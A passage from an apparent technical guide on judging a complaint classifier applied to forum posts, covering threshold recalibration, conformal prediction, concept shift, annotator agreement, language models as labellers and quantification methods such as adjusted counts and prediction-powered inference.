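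Suppose staff label 100 random posts and find 40 complaints, but the classifier had labelled 95 of them A. If nearly all the complaints have scores above 0.98 and the other posts have scores between 0.6 and 0.95, a threshold of about 0.97 would correct most of the errors. If complaints and other posts are spread evenly over the same range of scores, no threshold will help.

Staff shouldn't judge the new threshold on the posts they used to choose it. They need to set some labelled posts aside or label a new random sample.

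The first row of the table needs examples of both classes, but if the forum really is almost all complaints, 20 random posts may include nothing else. The company could then accept the overall result, but before relying on the classifier to find non-complaints, it would have to check more of the posts labelled B or add some non-complaints of its own.

Measuring the ranking also takes more labels than measuring accuracy. With 10 complaints and 90 other posts, an estimated ROC-AUC of 0.8 could easily be wrong by more than 0.1. That many labels are enough to tell a good ranking from a random one, but not to show that the classifier ranks posts slightly worse than it ranked emails.

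### Comments on medicine, programming, English and piano

*Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of a mixed result. Its classifier, trained on 20,000 comments from YouTube science channels, sorts comments into four categories. "Share" covers simple opinions, facts and questions about the content, "Explore" covers disagreement, and "Integrate" covers comments that combine or apply ideas. The fourth category is for all other comments, such as jokes and greetings, which build no knowledge.

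The classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.84 on science comments from videos it hadn't seen in training. To test it on four other channels, two people independently labelled 600 random comments from each. The last column of the table shows how well their labels agreed, which is a rough upper limit on the classifier's performance.

| Channel | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
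| Medicine | 90% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Programming | 88% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| English language | 82% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Piano | 75% | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The classifier worked about as well on medicine and programming as on science. It did worse on English and piano, mainly because of the Share category. In a larger set that included extra examples of rare categories, it misclassified 35% of the Share comments about English, and 30% of those about piano, as building no knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that learners on these channels share knowledge in ways missing from the training data, such as practising sentences. Retraining the classifier on examples of those comments would be more promising than discarding it, since it still recognised the Integrate category fairly well on all four channels.

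The science comments contained equal numbers from each category, while the new samples kept their natural proportions, which affects how to read these scores. On the English channel, 71% of comments built no knowledge, so a classifier that gave every comment that label would have been 71% accurate. About 11 of the 600 comments (1.8%) were Integrate. Macro-F1 gives those 11 as much influence as the roughly 400 in the largest category, so a few mistakes on them could change the score noticeably.

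Wang and colleagues chose the extra examples partly from the classifier's own predictions, which helped them find likely members of rare categories. They therefore use the larger set to diagnose errors and rely on the random samples to measure overall performance. Each new subject was represented by a single channel, so the results may reflect those four channels more than medicine or music teaching in general.

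### How many labels guarantee coverage of each class?

The company might want the classifier to return a set of possible classes when it is unsure, with a guarantee that the set will usually include the right one. Han and colleagues showed that unlabelled documents can't provide this guarantee for every class, and calculated how many labelled documents are needed. Their method scores how badly each possible class fits a document, and includes every class whose score is below that class's threshold. With too few labels, the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite, so the class is always included.

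The minimum number of labelled documents from each class is:

m = log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α), rounded up

Here K is the number of classes, 1 − α is the share of each class that the sets must cover, and 1 − δ is the required confidence that they do so for all classes at once. With two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the formula gives log(0.0125) / log(0.9) = 41.6, so the company needs 42 labels per class. With 60 classes, it would need 74 per class.

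With a small sample, the most cautious finite threshold is the highest score among the labelled members of a class. It covers too few of the class only if every labelled document falls among the 90% with the lowest scores, which has a chance of 0.9ᵐ for m documents. The method allows a chance of 0.0125 per class, so each class needs at least 42 labelled documents (0.9⁴² is 0.012, while 0.9⁴¹ is 0.013).

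Forty-two labels per class are the minimum for the guarantee, and a threshold at the highest observed score may let both classes into most sets. In a 60-class test of human action recognition, Han and colleagues compared their sets with those from an ordinary method that uses target labels but lacks this guarantee. Their sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class and still 2.3 times as large with 149.

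Rare classes require even more labelling. If only 5% of forum posts are not complaints, staff would have to label about 840 random posts to find 42 of them. Han and colleagues' bound, which also allows for an unlucky draw, requires more than twice as many. Staff can't reduce this work by using only posts that the classifier labelled B, because those are the members of B that it recognises most easily. A threshold based on them would be too strict for the ones it misses.

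### Audited conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to build such sets. An ordinary version, calibrated on target documents, can guarantee that the sets contain the right class 90% of the time on average. But the sets may always contain it for easy documents and often miss it for hard ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the target labels to learn where the old classifier fails, to try to make the success rate more even across documents.

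The company would first label a random sample of forum posts and split it in two. It would use the first part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the classifier's answer for each post is correct. The audit model can use the text, the classifier's confidence and other signals, such as how much the post differs from the emails. It has a similar task to the second model in *Suitability Filter*, but learns from the classifier's mistakes on the forum itself instead of from source documents.

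The audit model's estimate then replaces the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier labels a blunt post a complaint with 99% confidence, but the audit model estimates that such answers are right only 30% of the time. With two classes, the new probabilities are 30% for "complaint" and 70% for "not a complaint".

The second part of the sample sets the threshold. A simple score for how badly a class fits a post is 1 minus the class's new probability. Staff calculate this score for the correct class of each post. With 99 posts and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.75, every class with a probability of at least 25% goes into the set, so the blunt post gets both classes and someone can check it.

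The 90% guarantee holds on average, however bad the audit model is, as long as new posts come from the same forum as the labelled ones. But on a forum where 95% of posts are complaints, a method that always returned only "complaint" would meet the guarantee and miss every post that isn't a complaint. A second version of the method guarantees coverage separately for posts the audit model classifies as reliable and those it classifies as unreliable. This is closer to what the company needs, but unlike the guarantee from Han and colleagues, it does not hold for each class.

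Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and images, with between 200 and 5,000 target labels. In one test, a classifier trained to detect tumours in images from one hospital was applied to a collection in which 10% of the images came from another hospital. Where the classifier was unreliable, the prediction sets from ordinary conformal prediction contained the correct label for too few images. The audited versions contained it for more of them without making the sets much larger on average. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave larger sets that didn't separate easy images from hard ones well.

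The company's problem is harder in some ways because all its new documents come from a different source. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test text, and they note that a good audit model is difficult to train with very few labels, especially as some must be kept back for the threshold. With 100 labelled posts, the company might have 50 for each step, which is fewer than in any of their experiments. It would learn more by first using all 100 to measure the classifier's accuracy.

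## What if the human labels are unreliable or the category has changed its meaning?

Both of the company's explanations assume that "complaint" means the same thing on the forum as in the emails. A third possibility is that the classifier applies its old definition consistently, but that definition doesn't fit the new documents. Suppose staff counted any email that described a fault as a complaint, because people who wrote to customer service about a fault usually wanted it put right. On the forum, owners also describe faults to help one another: "Mine did that too. Tighten the screw under the hinge." If 95% of posts describe a fault, the classifier is right to label those posts complaints under the old definition, but the company would be wrong to conclude that 95% of posts come from dissatisfied customers.

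A change in what the category means is called concept shift. Staff can check for it by labelling the same random sample of posts twice, once by the rule used for emails and once by the definition the company now needs. If the classifier is accurate by both, the forum really is full of complaints. If it is inaccurate by both, it has failed to generalise. If it is accurate only by the email rule, the company needs training labels that follow the new definition.

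### What counts as hate speech

The meaning of "hate speech" varies widely between datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text. The creators wrote their own definition for 41 datasets, borrowed one for 71, and reported none for 23. Definitions also change over time, as when Meta and X revised their policies on transphobic speech.

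*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compares the definitions behind six popular hate speech datasets. An insult aimed at men or at white people can count as hate speech in HateXplain, but not in the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset. The Davidson dataset's definition doesn't mention target groups.

*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a new definition can change the labels. Law students relabeled posts from existing datasets under eleven definitions from Canadian criminal law, human rights codes and the rules of social media platforms. At least three students judged each post, and a majority vote decided whether it met any of the definitions.

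| Dataset | Posts relabelled | Hateful by the original labels | Hateful by the legal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext | 10 | 7 | 0 |

A classifier that reproduced the original Implicit Hate Speech labels perfectly would be only 55% accurate by the legal definitions, and every post it flagged would be a false positive. In one of those posts, the writer asked how anyone could lend money to a person who might be deported, which Luo and colleagues regard as discriminatory but not legally hate speech. The number of posts counted as hate speech fell in Implicit Hate Speech but rose in HateXplain, so a single adjustment could not correct for the change in both datasets. Both samples are tiny.

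Differences in definition don't explain every failure. Khurana and colleagues trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the others, and found that they did no better on datasets with similar definitions. Many also failed to follow the definition of their own dataset. Classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, for example, flagged insults aimed at white people, which its definition excludes. About two thirds of the training examples containing the word "white" were hateful, many because they claimed white superiority, so the classifiers may have learned to react to the word. Staff applying the "old definition" should therefore work from examples of how people labelled the emails as well as from any written rule.

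### Sixteen categories that nobody defined

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter", "budget" and "resume". Researchers have used it as the standard test for document classifiers since 2015, but its creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach worked out what the categories contain by reading the pages for their October 2026 audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*.

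The "budget" category turned out to include receipts, and the "resume" category to include business cards. Other researchers could not have known this. Gu and colleagues (2023) used receipts, and Sheikh and colleagues (2025) used business cards, to test whether classifiers detect pages that fit none of the categories. A classifier that confidently labelled a receipt "budget" would have failed such a test even though it had learned that label from its training data.

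Larson and Leach wrote criteria for each category, and seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages over about two years. They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. About 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted two or more. The error rate was 1.5% for pages labelled as resumes but 31% for those labelled as letters, many of which were memos.

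These errors also affected how well classifiers worked on new documents. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages from other sources, mostly recent ones, that clearly belonged to the original categories. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the image of a page, scored 83.7% on them after training on the original labels and 97.2% after training on corrected ones. Almost all of the improvement was on handwritten pages. Bad labels in the source domain had caused part of the apparent failure to generalise.

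### Writing a definition and labelling the posts

Staff should write down what counts as a complaint and try the definition on a few dozen forum posts before they label the test sample. The trial will turn up cases that did not occur in the emails, such as sarcasm, requests for new features, or anger at a delivery firm. Larson and Leach kept revising their criteria as new cases appeared. For example, they found scanned cheques under both "budget" and "invoice", and assigned them to "budget" because cheques were more common there (8.8% of pages against 3.8%). After changing the definition, staff need to recheck the posts they have already labelled.

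A short definition may not be enough to make labels consistent. Ross, Rist and colleagues (*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, 2017) showed a definition of hate speech to one group of internet users and not to another. Seeing the definition moved people's opinions towards it but didn't make them agree with one another more. Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions. Staff can also mark the words that led them to each label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends this because its researchers couldn't tell what their annotators had been reacting to.

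At least two people should label each post independently, without seeing the classifier's answer. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. Only some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they did make them more confident, and people adopted them so often that the mix of labels changed significantly. When the researchers scored the language model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its measured performance rose. Staff who saw "complaint, 98%" beside every post would probably agree with the classifier too often as well.

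Annotators also need a way to say that a post fits neither class, or that they can't tell. Otherwise they would have to label an advertisement or a post in another language A or B. The law students who worked with Luo and colleagues marked 5.7% of posts "unclear". Larson and Leach's annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the project leader reviewed every "no" and "unsure".

When two staff members label a text differently, both labels should be kept, even if a third person then decides between them. Wang, Caines and Hutchings found nine datasets whose creators had thrown out every text that annotators disagreed about. A test set built that way contains only the easier cases, so it would tend to make the company's classifier look better than it is.

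### Cohen's kappa

Two people can agree often just because they both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e, if each person kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures that work for more than two annotators. On a sample of 1,500 RVL-CDIP pages, the annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, which researchers usually describe as substantial agreement.

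Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly everything belongs to one class. Suppose two annotators label 200 forum posts:

| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 189 | 5 | 194 |
| First annotator: B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 194 | 6 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 95% of the posts. Each gives label A to 97% of them, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.14. If each had given label A to half the posts and they had still agreed on 95%, kappa would be 0.90.

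Careful annotators can produce a kappa as low as 0.14 when almost all the posts belong to one class. If 99.5% of the posts were complaints and each annotator independently mislabelled 2.6% of posts, the expected result would be almost exactly this table. At the same error rate, they would reach a kappa of 0.90 on a collection with equal numbers of each class.

The low kappa does reflect a problem with class B. The annotators agreed on only one of the 11 posts that either of them labelled B, so their B labels can't support an estimate of the classifier's recall for that class. Their A labels are still good evidence that most of the forum is A. The company should report the whole table, or at least the agreement for each class, alongside kappa.

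Perfect agreement can be uninformative too. If both annotators label every post A, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) recorded how research papers describe their annotators. Its own annotators agreed perfectly on the category "political orientation" because there were no positive cases to find. For other rare categories, Krippendorff's alpha can be negative.

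### How annotator errors limit measured accuracy

If annotators mislabel 5% of posts, a perfect classifier will appear to be 95% accurate. The agreement formula for two classifiers with independent errors also applies to a classifier and an annotator. If the classifier's true accuracy is a and the annotators' error rate is e, the measured accuracy is:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy with 5% annotator error |
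|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 15% | 18.5% |

With label errors of this size, the company can still distinguish 15% accuracy from 95%, but its estimates for a rare class will be much less reliable. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 posts are not complaints (class B), and annotators mislabel 5% of each class. They would label 190 of those 200 posts B, along with 490 real complaints. A perfect classifier would then appear to have a recall of 28% for B (190 out of 680). Having a third person check every post that anyone labelled B would remove many of the false B labels.

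The 95% limit no longer applies if the classifier and the annotators make the same mistakes. If annotators mislabel 5% of the examples, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% could have a measured accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

RVL-CDIP is an extreme case of overlap. Developers have reported accuracy of up to 98.8% on its test pages, although more than 10% of those pages have label errors. A model can score that high only by reproducing most of the errors. Larson and Leach looked at 1,166 test pages whose category they had corrected. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, gave the original label for 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 15.7%.

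One reason is that lawyers had stamped identification codes on most pages. Similar documents often had neighbouring numbers, so a model could use the code to predict the original label even when the page's content didn't support it. Software that searches for label errors can miss these mistakes because it usually relies on a model trained on the same labels.

The company's staff may have made repeated mistakes when they labeled the emails, such as treating every blunt message as a complaint. If the same people label the forum posts, they could mark the classifier's errors as correct. At least one annotator should be someone who did not label the emails.

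### When people reasonably disagree

The calculations above assume that every post has a correct label, but some posts may not have one. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites a case in which two professional moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46. It also describes research in which people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were less likely to see speech against Black people as a hate crime. Averaging such judgements hides the labelers' disagreement about values.

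Wang, Caines and Hutchings use a distinction from Röttger and colleagues (2022). Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one set definition, so disagreement means someone made a mistake or the definition is unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so disagreement is part of the result. The company can reasonably prescribe a definition if it wants to know which posts need a reply. If it wants to know how readers see the forum, it should keep the range of opinions.

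Disagreement among annotators limits what a single accuracy figure can mean. Suppose a company has five people label every post as a complaint or not. They all agree on 80% of the posts and split three to two on the other 20%. A classifier that always matches the majority is 100% accurate by majority vote, but it agrees with a randomly chosen annotator only 92% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.6). No classifier that gives one label per post could exceed that 92%. If 30% of the posts are unanimous complaints, the share of complaints could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how the company counts the split posts. The company should report accuracy separately for the unanimous and split posts.

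The rule for combining annotators' votes can change the category. By majority vote, 5.8% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset are hate speech, while most are "offensive". For their tests, Shubeli and colleagues also counted an offensive tweet as hate if at least one annotator had called it hate, and left out the other offensive tweets. Tweets added by this rule made up 69.8% of their hate examples.

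### Language models as annotators

A language model can quickly apply a written definition to thousands of posts, and several recent studies found that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models, three doctoral students and crowd workers labelled the same texts using the same instructions. Models agreed more with the students on tasks where the students agreed more with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less than the models did. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, the best of six models matched human labels 79.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2% of the time.

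Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 language tasks in 2025. According to a summary in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), no model was consistently the best, and the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The same paper discusses a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, and warns that the test is unreliable when people often disagree with each other. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* found agreement too low to trust either people or models, and recommends checking models again for every task.

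Similar agreement scores can also hide different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. The hardest question was what happened to the chatbot's original claim. On that question, kappa was 0.52 between Llama and an expert (320 responses) and 0.54 between two people (100 responses). But where the two people agreed on one of the four possible outcomes, Llama chose the same one only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers reduced the outcomes to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the figure rose to 85.2%.

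The main objection to the company using a language model's labels is that the model's errors may all be in the same direction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are complaints. A tired annotator mislabels 50 complaints and 50 other posts, while a language model mislabels 100 blunt posts that aren't complaints. Both are 90% accurate, but the share of posts labeled as complaints is still 20% with the annotator and rises to 30% with the model. If the company's classifier also mislabels those blunt posts as complaints, checking it against the model's labels would hide those 100 errors.

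Using several models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Clinical Intent Extraction*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) had three language models label planned actions in medical notes, such as repeating a blood test. They accepted labels on which the models largely agreed and sent the rest to people. In a check of the accepted labels, 88.4% matched human decisions.

One advantage of a prompted model is that it hasn't learned the mistakes in the source labels, but it needs the definition of each class as well as the name. The "budget" category in RVL-CDIP, for example, includes cheques, which a model can't infer from the name alone. When Larson and Leach gave Llama 4 Maverick the text of each RVL-CDIP page and only the names of the 16 categories, it matched 67.6% of the original labels, and 72.8% after they had corrected or removed the bad ones.

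The company could give a language model its written definition and have it label all 10,000 posts, but should test both the model and the classifier against the human labels. It should check especially closely the blunt posts that people labelled B, where the model and the classifier are most likely to make the same mistake.

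## How can the true share of each class be estimated?

The company may not need to know which posts are complaints, only how many are. Researchers call this task quantification. The estimate can be right even when the classifier makes many mistakes, as long as they cancel out. A classifier that misses 40 complaints and wrongly flags 40 other posts still gives the right share. González and colleagues list market research, epidemiology and ecology among the fields that use quantification. Marine biologists, for example, estimate the mix of plankton species from photographs of seawater.

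Most quantification methods need only labelled source documents and unlabelled target documents.

### Correcting the count with the old error rates

The adjusted count starts from the equation for the predicted share:

predicted share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides leaves (recall − false-positive rate) × prevalence on the right, so:

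prevalence = (predicted share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The analyst measures recall and the false-positive rate on held-out source documents. For the company's classifier, these are 0.95 and 0.05. If it labelled 59% of the documents in a collection as A, the estimated true share of A would be (0.59 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 60%. For the forum, the estimate is 100%.

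The division magnifies errors when the two rates are close together. With a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 45%, an error of one percentage point in the predicted share changes the estimate by 20 points. Among the 100 worst adjusted counts in one experiment by González and colleagues, 46 had a denominator below 0.05, and 36 gave impossible shares that had to be cut back to 0% or 100%. The largest errors came from training sets in which only 2% of documents belonged to one class, which makes the rate for that class hard to measure.

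### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extended this correction to any number of classes. They call their method black-box shift estimation because it uses the classifier's output without needing access to its internals. For each class, the method estimates a weight w, the class's share of the target domain divided by its share of the source domain.

In the company's confusion matrix, 19% of all emails were complaints that the classifier labelled A, and 4% were other emails that it labelled A. Another 1% were complaints labelled B, and 76% were other emails labelled B. If the classifier now labels 59% of a new collection A and 41% B, the weights must satisfy:

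0.19 × w_A + 0.04 × w_B = 0.59

0.01 × w_A + 0.76 × w_B = 0.41

The solution is w_A = 3 and w_B = 0.5. Complaints are three times as common in the collection as in the emails, so they make up 60% of it. Everything else is half as common and makes up the other 40%. These shares match the adjusted count, as they always do with two classes. With ten classes, there would be ten equations. Developers can also use the weights to retrain the classifier for the new mix, by giving each complaint in the training data a weight of 3 and every other email a weight of 0.5.

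The method requires that the change be label shift, that every class in the target domain also occur in the source domain, and that the equations have a single solution. They don't have one if the classifier can't distinguish between two classes. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true shares as both collections grow, although a weak classifier needs more documents.

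### The expectation-maximisation method

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels. These probabilities become wrong when the class mix changes, but correcting them requires the new class mix, which is what the analyst wants to find. The method therefore alternates between the two:

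1. Start by assuming that the class shares are the same as in the source domain.
2. Adjust each document's probabilities to fit the current class shares. With two classes, this means multiplying the document's odds of belonging to A by the current overall odds of A, divided by the odds in the source.
3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new class shares, and go back to step 2 until the shares stop changing.

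For example, in the source domain of the classifier that looks for the word "refund", half the documents belonged to A. A document there had a 75% chance of belonging to A if it contained the word and a 12.5% chance if it didn't. In the target domain, 78% of documents contain the word, so the first average is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125, or 61.25%.

The overall odds of A have risen from 1 to about 1.58. This raises the probability of A to 83% for a document with the word (odds of 4.74, up from 3) and to 18% for a document without it. The new average is 68%. The next two rounds give 73% and 75%, and the estimate eventually settles at 80%.

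The first average, 61.25%, is the prevalence in this example under covariate shift, and the final estimate, 80%, is the prevalence under label shift. The estimate moves from 61.25% to 80% because every adjustment assumes that only the class mix has changed.

This method did best in a 2022 competition for quantification methods, according to González and colleagues, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities to start from. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that ordinary temperature scaling isn't always enough. On one image dataset, it left the average predictions systematically different from the true class shares, even when the class mix hadn't changed. Adding a separate constant for each class reduced the difference.

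### An estimate of 80% when the truth is 12%

All three methods assume label shift, so they can't reveal that a classifier has failed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the predicted shares change if and only if the true shares do. Accepting those conditions for the forum means assuming that the classifier still works there.

The adjusted count can be badly wrong in a new domain. Verma's fake-news classifier labelled 80% of articles on new topics as fake, when only 11.9% were. On held-out source articles, its recall was about 100% and its false-positive rate about 0%, so the adjusted count is (0.80 − 0) / (1 − 0), which is still 80%.

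The formula itself is sound. With the classifier's actual false-positive rate on the new topics, about 77%, it gives (0.799 − 0.772) / (0.999 − 0.772), or 12%. But measuring that rate requires labeled articles on the new topics.

Black-box shift estimation would also give 80%, since there are only two classes. The expectation-maximisation method would do little better if the classifier was nearly certain about most articles. The first average would be close to 80%, and a probability of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, so a moderate change in the class shares would leave that probability close to 1. The fewer errors a classifier makes in the source domain, the less any of these methods corrects its output in the target domain.

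### Does the label come before the text?

An analyst without target labels must choose between assumptions. In *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, Card and Smith (2018) suggest asking how the labels were produced.

Some labels exist before the text and influence it. Card and Smith call these intrinsic labels, and their main example is authorship, since each author tends to use certain words and styles. If one author's share of a collection grows, that author's documents should still read as before, so label shift is a reasonable assumption.

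Other labels come from people who read the finished text, such as annotators who judge whether a news article presents an issue in moral terms. Card and Smith call these extrinsic labels. Trained annotators should judge the same text the same way whatever its source, which is the covariate shift assumption. The natural estimate of a class's share is then the average of the classifier's probabilities for that class, provided they are well calibrated. Card and Smith argue that most annotation in the social sciences produces extrinsic labels, although nearly all earlier work on quantification had assumed label shift.

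"Complaint" could be an intrinsic or an extrinsic label. It is intrinsic if a customer sets out to complain and then chooses the words, and extrinsic if the company defines a complaint as any post that its staff would judge to be one. Intrinsic labels justify assuming label shift only if nothing else affects how people write, and customers may complain differently on a public forum than by email. Extrinsic labels justify averaging the probabilities only if the classifier has learned how staff judge texts like these. If it is 98% confident on average about both its A labels and its B labels, the average probability of a complaint is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 93%. This is close to the predicted share of 95%, and it is wrong if the confidence is misplaced.

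Card and Smith tested their argument on four collections, training on documents from one period and estimating class shares in a later one. Two collections had extrinsic labels: the framing of news articles and whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful. The other two had intrinsic labels: the city a Yelp review came from and the mood of tweets, as shown by emoticons that the researchers removed from the text.

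On the extrinsic labels, averaging probabilities worked best when Card and Smith had tuned the classifier for calibration instead of F1. The adjusted count was worse on average than plain counting. On the intrinsic labels, no method was significantly better than all the others. The adjusted count had a clear advantage only when they deleted tweets to create a large change in the class mix. The natural changes in their data were mostly small, so these tests are weaker evidence about a case like the forum, where the predicted share has jumped from 23% to 95%.

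Plain counting did worse on average than ignoring the new documents and assuming the class shares hadn't changed. Card and Smith warn that every method can still produce large errors. If the target documents are available, they recommend labelling a random sample of a few hundred and reporting the share in each class. Even in a simulation where they knew the correct form of the model, the random sample gave better estimates than a classifier trained on the same number of labels.

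### From electronics to books

González and colleagues compared six quantification methods on positive and negative Amazon reviews. Each method learned from 5,000 reviews and then estimated the share of positive ones in samples of 500. The researchers varied the share of positive reviews, the kind of product, or both. The table shows the average error of four of the methods in percentage points. The first row averages the results for rises and falls in the share of positive reviews.

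| What changed | Plain count | Adjusted count | Average probability | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share, by 50 points | 16.7 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| Electronics to books, 50% positive in both | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Electronics to books, 50% to 75% positive | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| Electronics to books, 50% to 25% positive | 2.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 13.3 |

The expectation-maximisation method was by far the best of the four when only the class mix changed, and the worst when book reviews entirely replaced electronics reviews. It was much more accurate when the share of book reviews rose by only 40 points and the positive share rose from 50% to 75%, with an average error of 2.5 points, compared with 10.9 for averaging probabilities.

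The plain count did well in the last row by luck. A classifier that overestimates the share of positive reviews in one situation and underestimates it in another will sometimes be right in between. González and colleagues saw similar coincidences when they changed the number of stars that counted as positive, a form of concept shift. All six methods became less accurate as the two definitions of "positive" moved apart, but in some tests this error partly cancelled another.

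They also tested a change to only part of one class, by adding or removing positive book reviews. This made the more sophisticated methods less accurate because it changed what the average positive review looked like. A forum could change in this way if complaints about one faulty product suddenly increased.

None of the six methods handled every kind of shift. González and colleagues add that there is no general way to reliably tell which kind has occurred, so an analyst can't simply pick the method that suits it. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) also found that averaging probabilities did best under covariate shift, ahead of three methods designed for label shift.

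### Correcting the count with new labels

A small labelled sample from the forum removes the need to choose. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine such a sample with predictions for the whole collection. The method measures how far the predictions are off in the sample and subtracts that error from the overall result:

estimate = average prediction on all documents − average of (prediction − label) on the labelled sample

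A prediction or label is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. Suppose the classifier labelled 95% of all the posts A, and staff label a random sample of 100. In that sample, the classifier put 95 posts in class A and staff put 40 there. The average error is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so the estimated share of class A is 0.95 − 0.55, or 40%. If staff had labelled all 100 posts A, the average error would have been −0.05 and the estimate 100%.

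The adjusted count also corrects the predicted share, but it uses error rates measured on the emails. Prediction-powered inference measures the error on the forum itself, so it needs no assumption about how the two domains differ. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula and call it the "difference estimator".

The method's two main requirements are that the labelled posts are a random sample of the collection and that the classifier's predictions do not depend on those posts' labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second requirement. If the company retrained its classifier on the 100 posts and then measured the classifier's errors on the same posts, it would underestimate those errors.

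*Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) connects the method to cases where only the source documents have labels. This version has to assume label shift again, so the company couldn't use it to find out whether the classifier had failed.

### What near-uniform predictions add

The method stays valid when predictions are bad, but bad predictions don't make the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval is:

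estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − label) / n + variance of the predictions / N)

Here n is the number of labelled documents and N is the number of unlabelled ones. Since N is usually much larger, the width depends mainly on how much the errors vary.

If a classifier predicts A for every post, the average prediction is 1 in both the whole collection and the sample. The estimate is then 1 − (1 − share of A among the sample's labels), which equals the share of A among those labels. The errors vary exactly as much as the labels do, so the interval is also the same as the one calculated from the labels alone.

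The table shows the margin of error, in percentage points, for three collections, each with 100 labelled documents and 10,000 others. In the second, all the complaints are among the posts that the classifier labelled A. The third has the same confusion matrix as the company's emails.

| Labelled A by the classifier | Truly A | Labels alone | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | ±9.6 | ±9.6 |
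| 95% | 40% | ±9.6 | ±9.8 |
| 23% | 20% | ±7.8 | ±4.4 |

In the third collection, where the classifier classifies about 95% of documents correctly, using its predictions improves the estimate as much as roughly 215 extra labels would. In the second, using the predictions makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the labels alone. Like other intervals based on the normal approximation, these intervals are too narrow when nearly all the labels or errors are the same.

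*PPI++* (2023) avoids the loss in the second row by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average prediction on all documents + average of (label − λ × prediction) on the labelled sample

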